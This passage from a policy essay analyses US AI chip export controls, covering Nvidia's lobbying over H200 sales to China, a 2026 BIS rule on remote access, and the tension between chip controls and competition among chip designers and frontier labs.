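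The US government's decision to consider H200 sales to China followed what *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips to China*, a critical commentary, calls "relentless lobbying" by Nvidia. The lobbying is weak evidence that Nvidia controls policy, because the administration had other reasons to approve the sales. President Trump had announced in December 2025 that the government would take 25% of the revenue, and the administration wanted Chinese companies to keep relying on American chips.

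Nvidia has lost some of these arguments. It wrote off billions of dollars of H20 stock in 2025 when the government suddenly required licences. The November 2026 rule tightened controls on several of its Asian markets. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) reports that the rule came days after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that House Democrats were meanwhile seeking records on whether officials had mishandled a chip-diversion investigation involving Nvidia and the Singapore data-centre company Megaspeed. BIS, which normally writes such rules itself, announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written this one and directed BIS to issue it (Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote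 Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026)). BIS may therefore have lost some of the administration's trust.

Ties between chip designers and AI labs can change what a company lobbies for. A company that only sells chips loses money when the government closes a market, and Nvidia has opposed many of the controls. A lab gains when foreign competitors can't get chips, and Anthropic has publicly supported tighter controls on China. A company that owns both businesses has to weigh these interests against each other. In theory, integration could turn some opponents of chip controls into supporters, but they would not be neutral advisers on which countries are dangerous, because they would benefit commercially from their rivals having fewer chips.

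### The conflict with competition policy

Competition authorities generally want more chip designers and more labs, while officials who control chips benefit from having fewer. Aguirre argues more broadly that slowing AI development to reduce its risks could contradict policies meant to strengthen competition, and that measures that help consumers in the short term might raise the risks from frontier AI later. He also points to Broadcom's attempt to buy Qualcomm, which President Trump blocked in 2018 on national security grounds. That decision also kept the chip industry from becoming more concentrated, so the two aims don't always conflict.

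Competition among chip designers seems to conflict only mildly with government control. If Google, Amazon and several labs took half of Nvidia's business, officials would have more designers to deal with, but TSMC would still make the chips and three companies would still supply the memory. BIS could apply the same presumption to every design that reached the foundry. Competition among foundries would weaken a government's control the most, especially if a Chinese company learned to make accelerators as good as TSMC's. American labs' custom chips do little to bring that about.

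The conflict between overseeing AI labs and keeping the market open to new ones is sharper at the stage of training models. Every new frontier lab is another company to audit, and another that might release a dangerous model or have one stolen. The accord would also be harder to run with thirty signatories. Yet a rule that only the largest companies can afford to follow would protect them from newcomers, and those large companies would have helped write it. Governments can limit this problem by setting duties according to how much computing power a lab uses, as Sastry and colleagues proposed when they advised exempting small-scale computing.

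Some remedies for concentrated markets could conflict with chip controls. A rule that suppliers must treat all labs alike would need an exception for customers who fail security checks, and a supplier with its own lab could use that exception against a rival. Authorities could reduce this risk by having a government office, not the supplier, decide who fails. Other measures would serve both competition and export control. For example, if competition authorities received confidential reports on who gets chips, when and on what terms, export-control officials could also use them.

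Few governments have this choice. The American rules work because American companies design the chips and make the design software and much of the factory equipment, and because the United States can put pressure on other countries. BIS has said that governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or a stricter export status. Malaysia and Brazil can't impose anything similar on Nvidia. Having more chip designers in more countries would make them more independent, even if it weakened the controls.

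The American government buys AI too, so it has its own reasons to want several companies selling it. After a dispute with Anthropic over the military use of Claude, the Department of War moved at least two-thirds of its AI work to other companies' models and promised never again to depend on a single provider. It could do this only because other labs sold frontier models.
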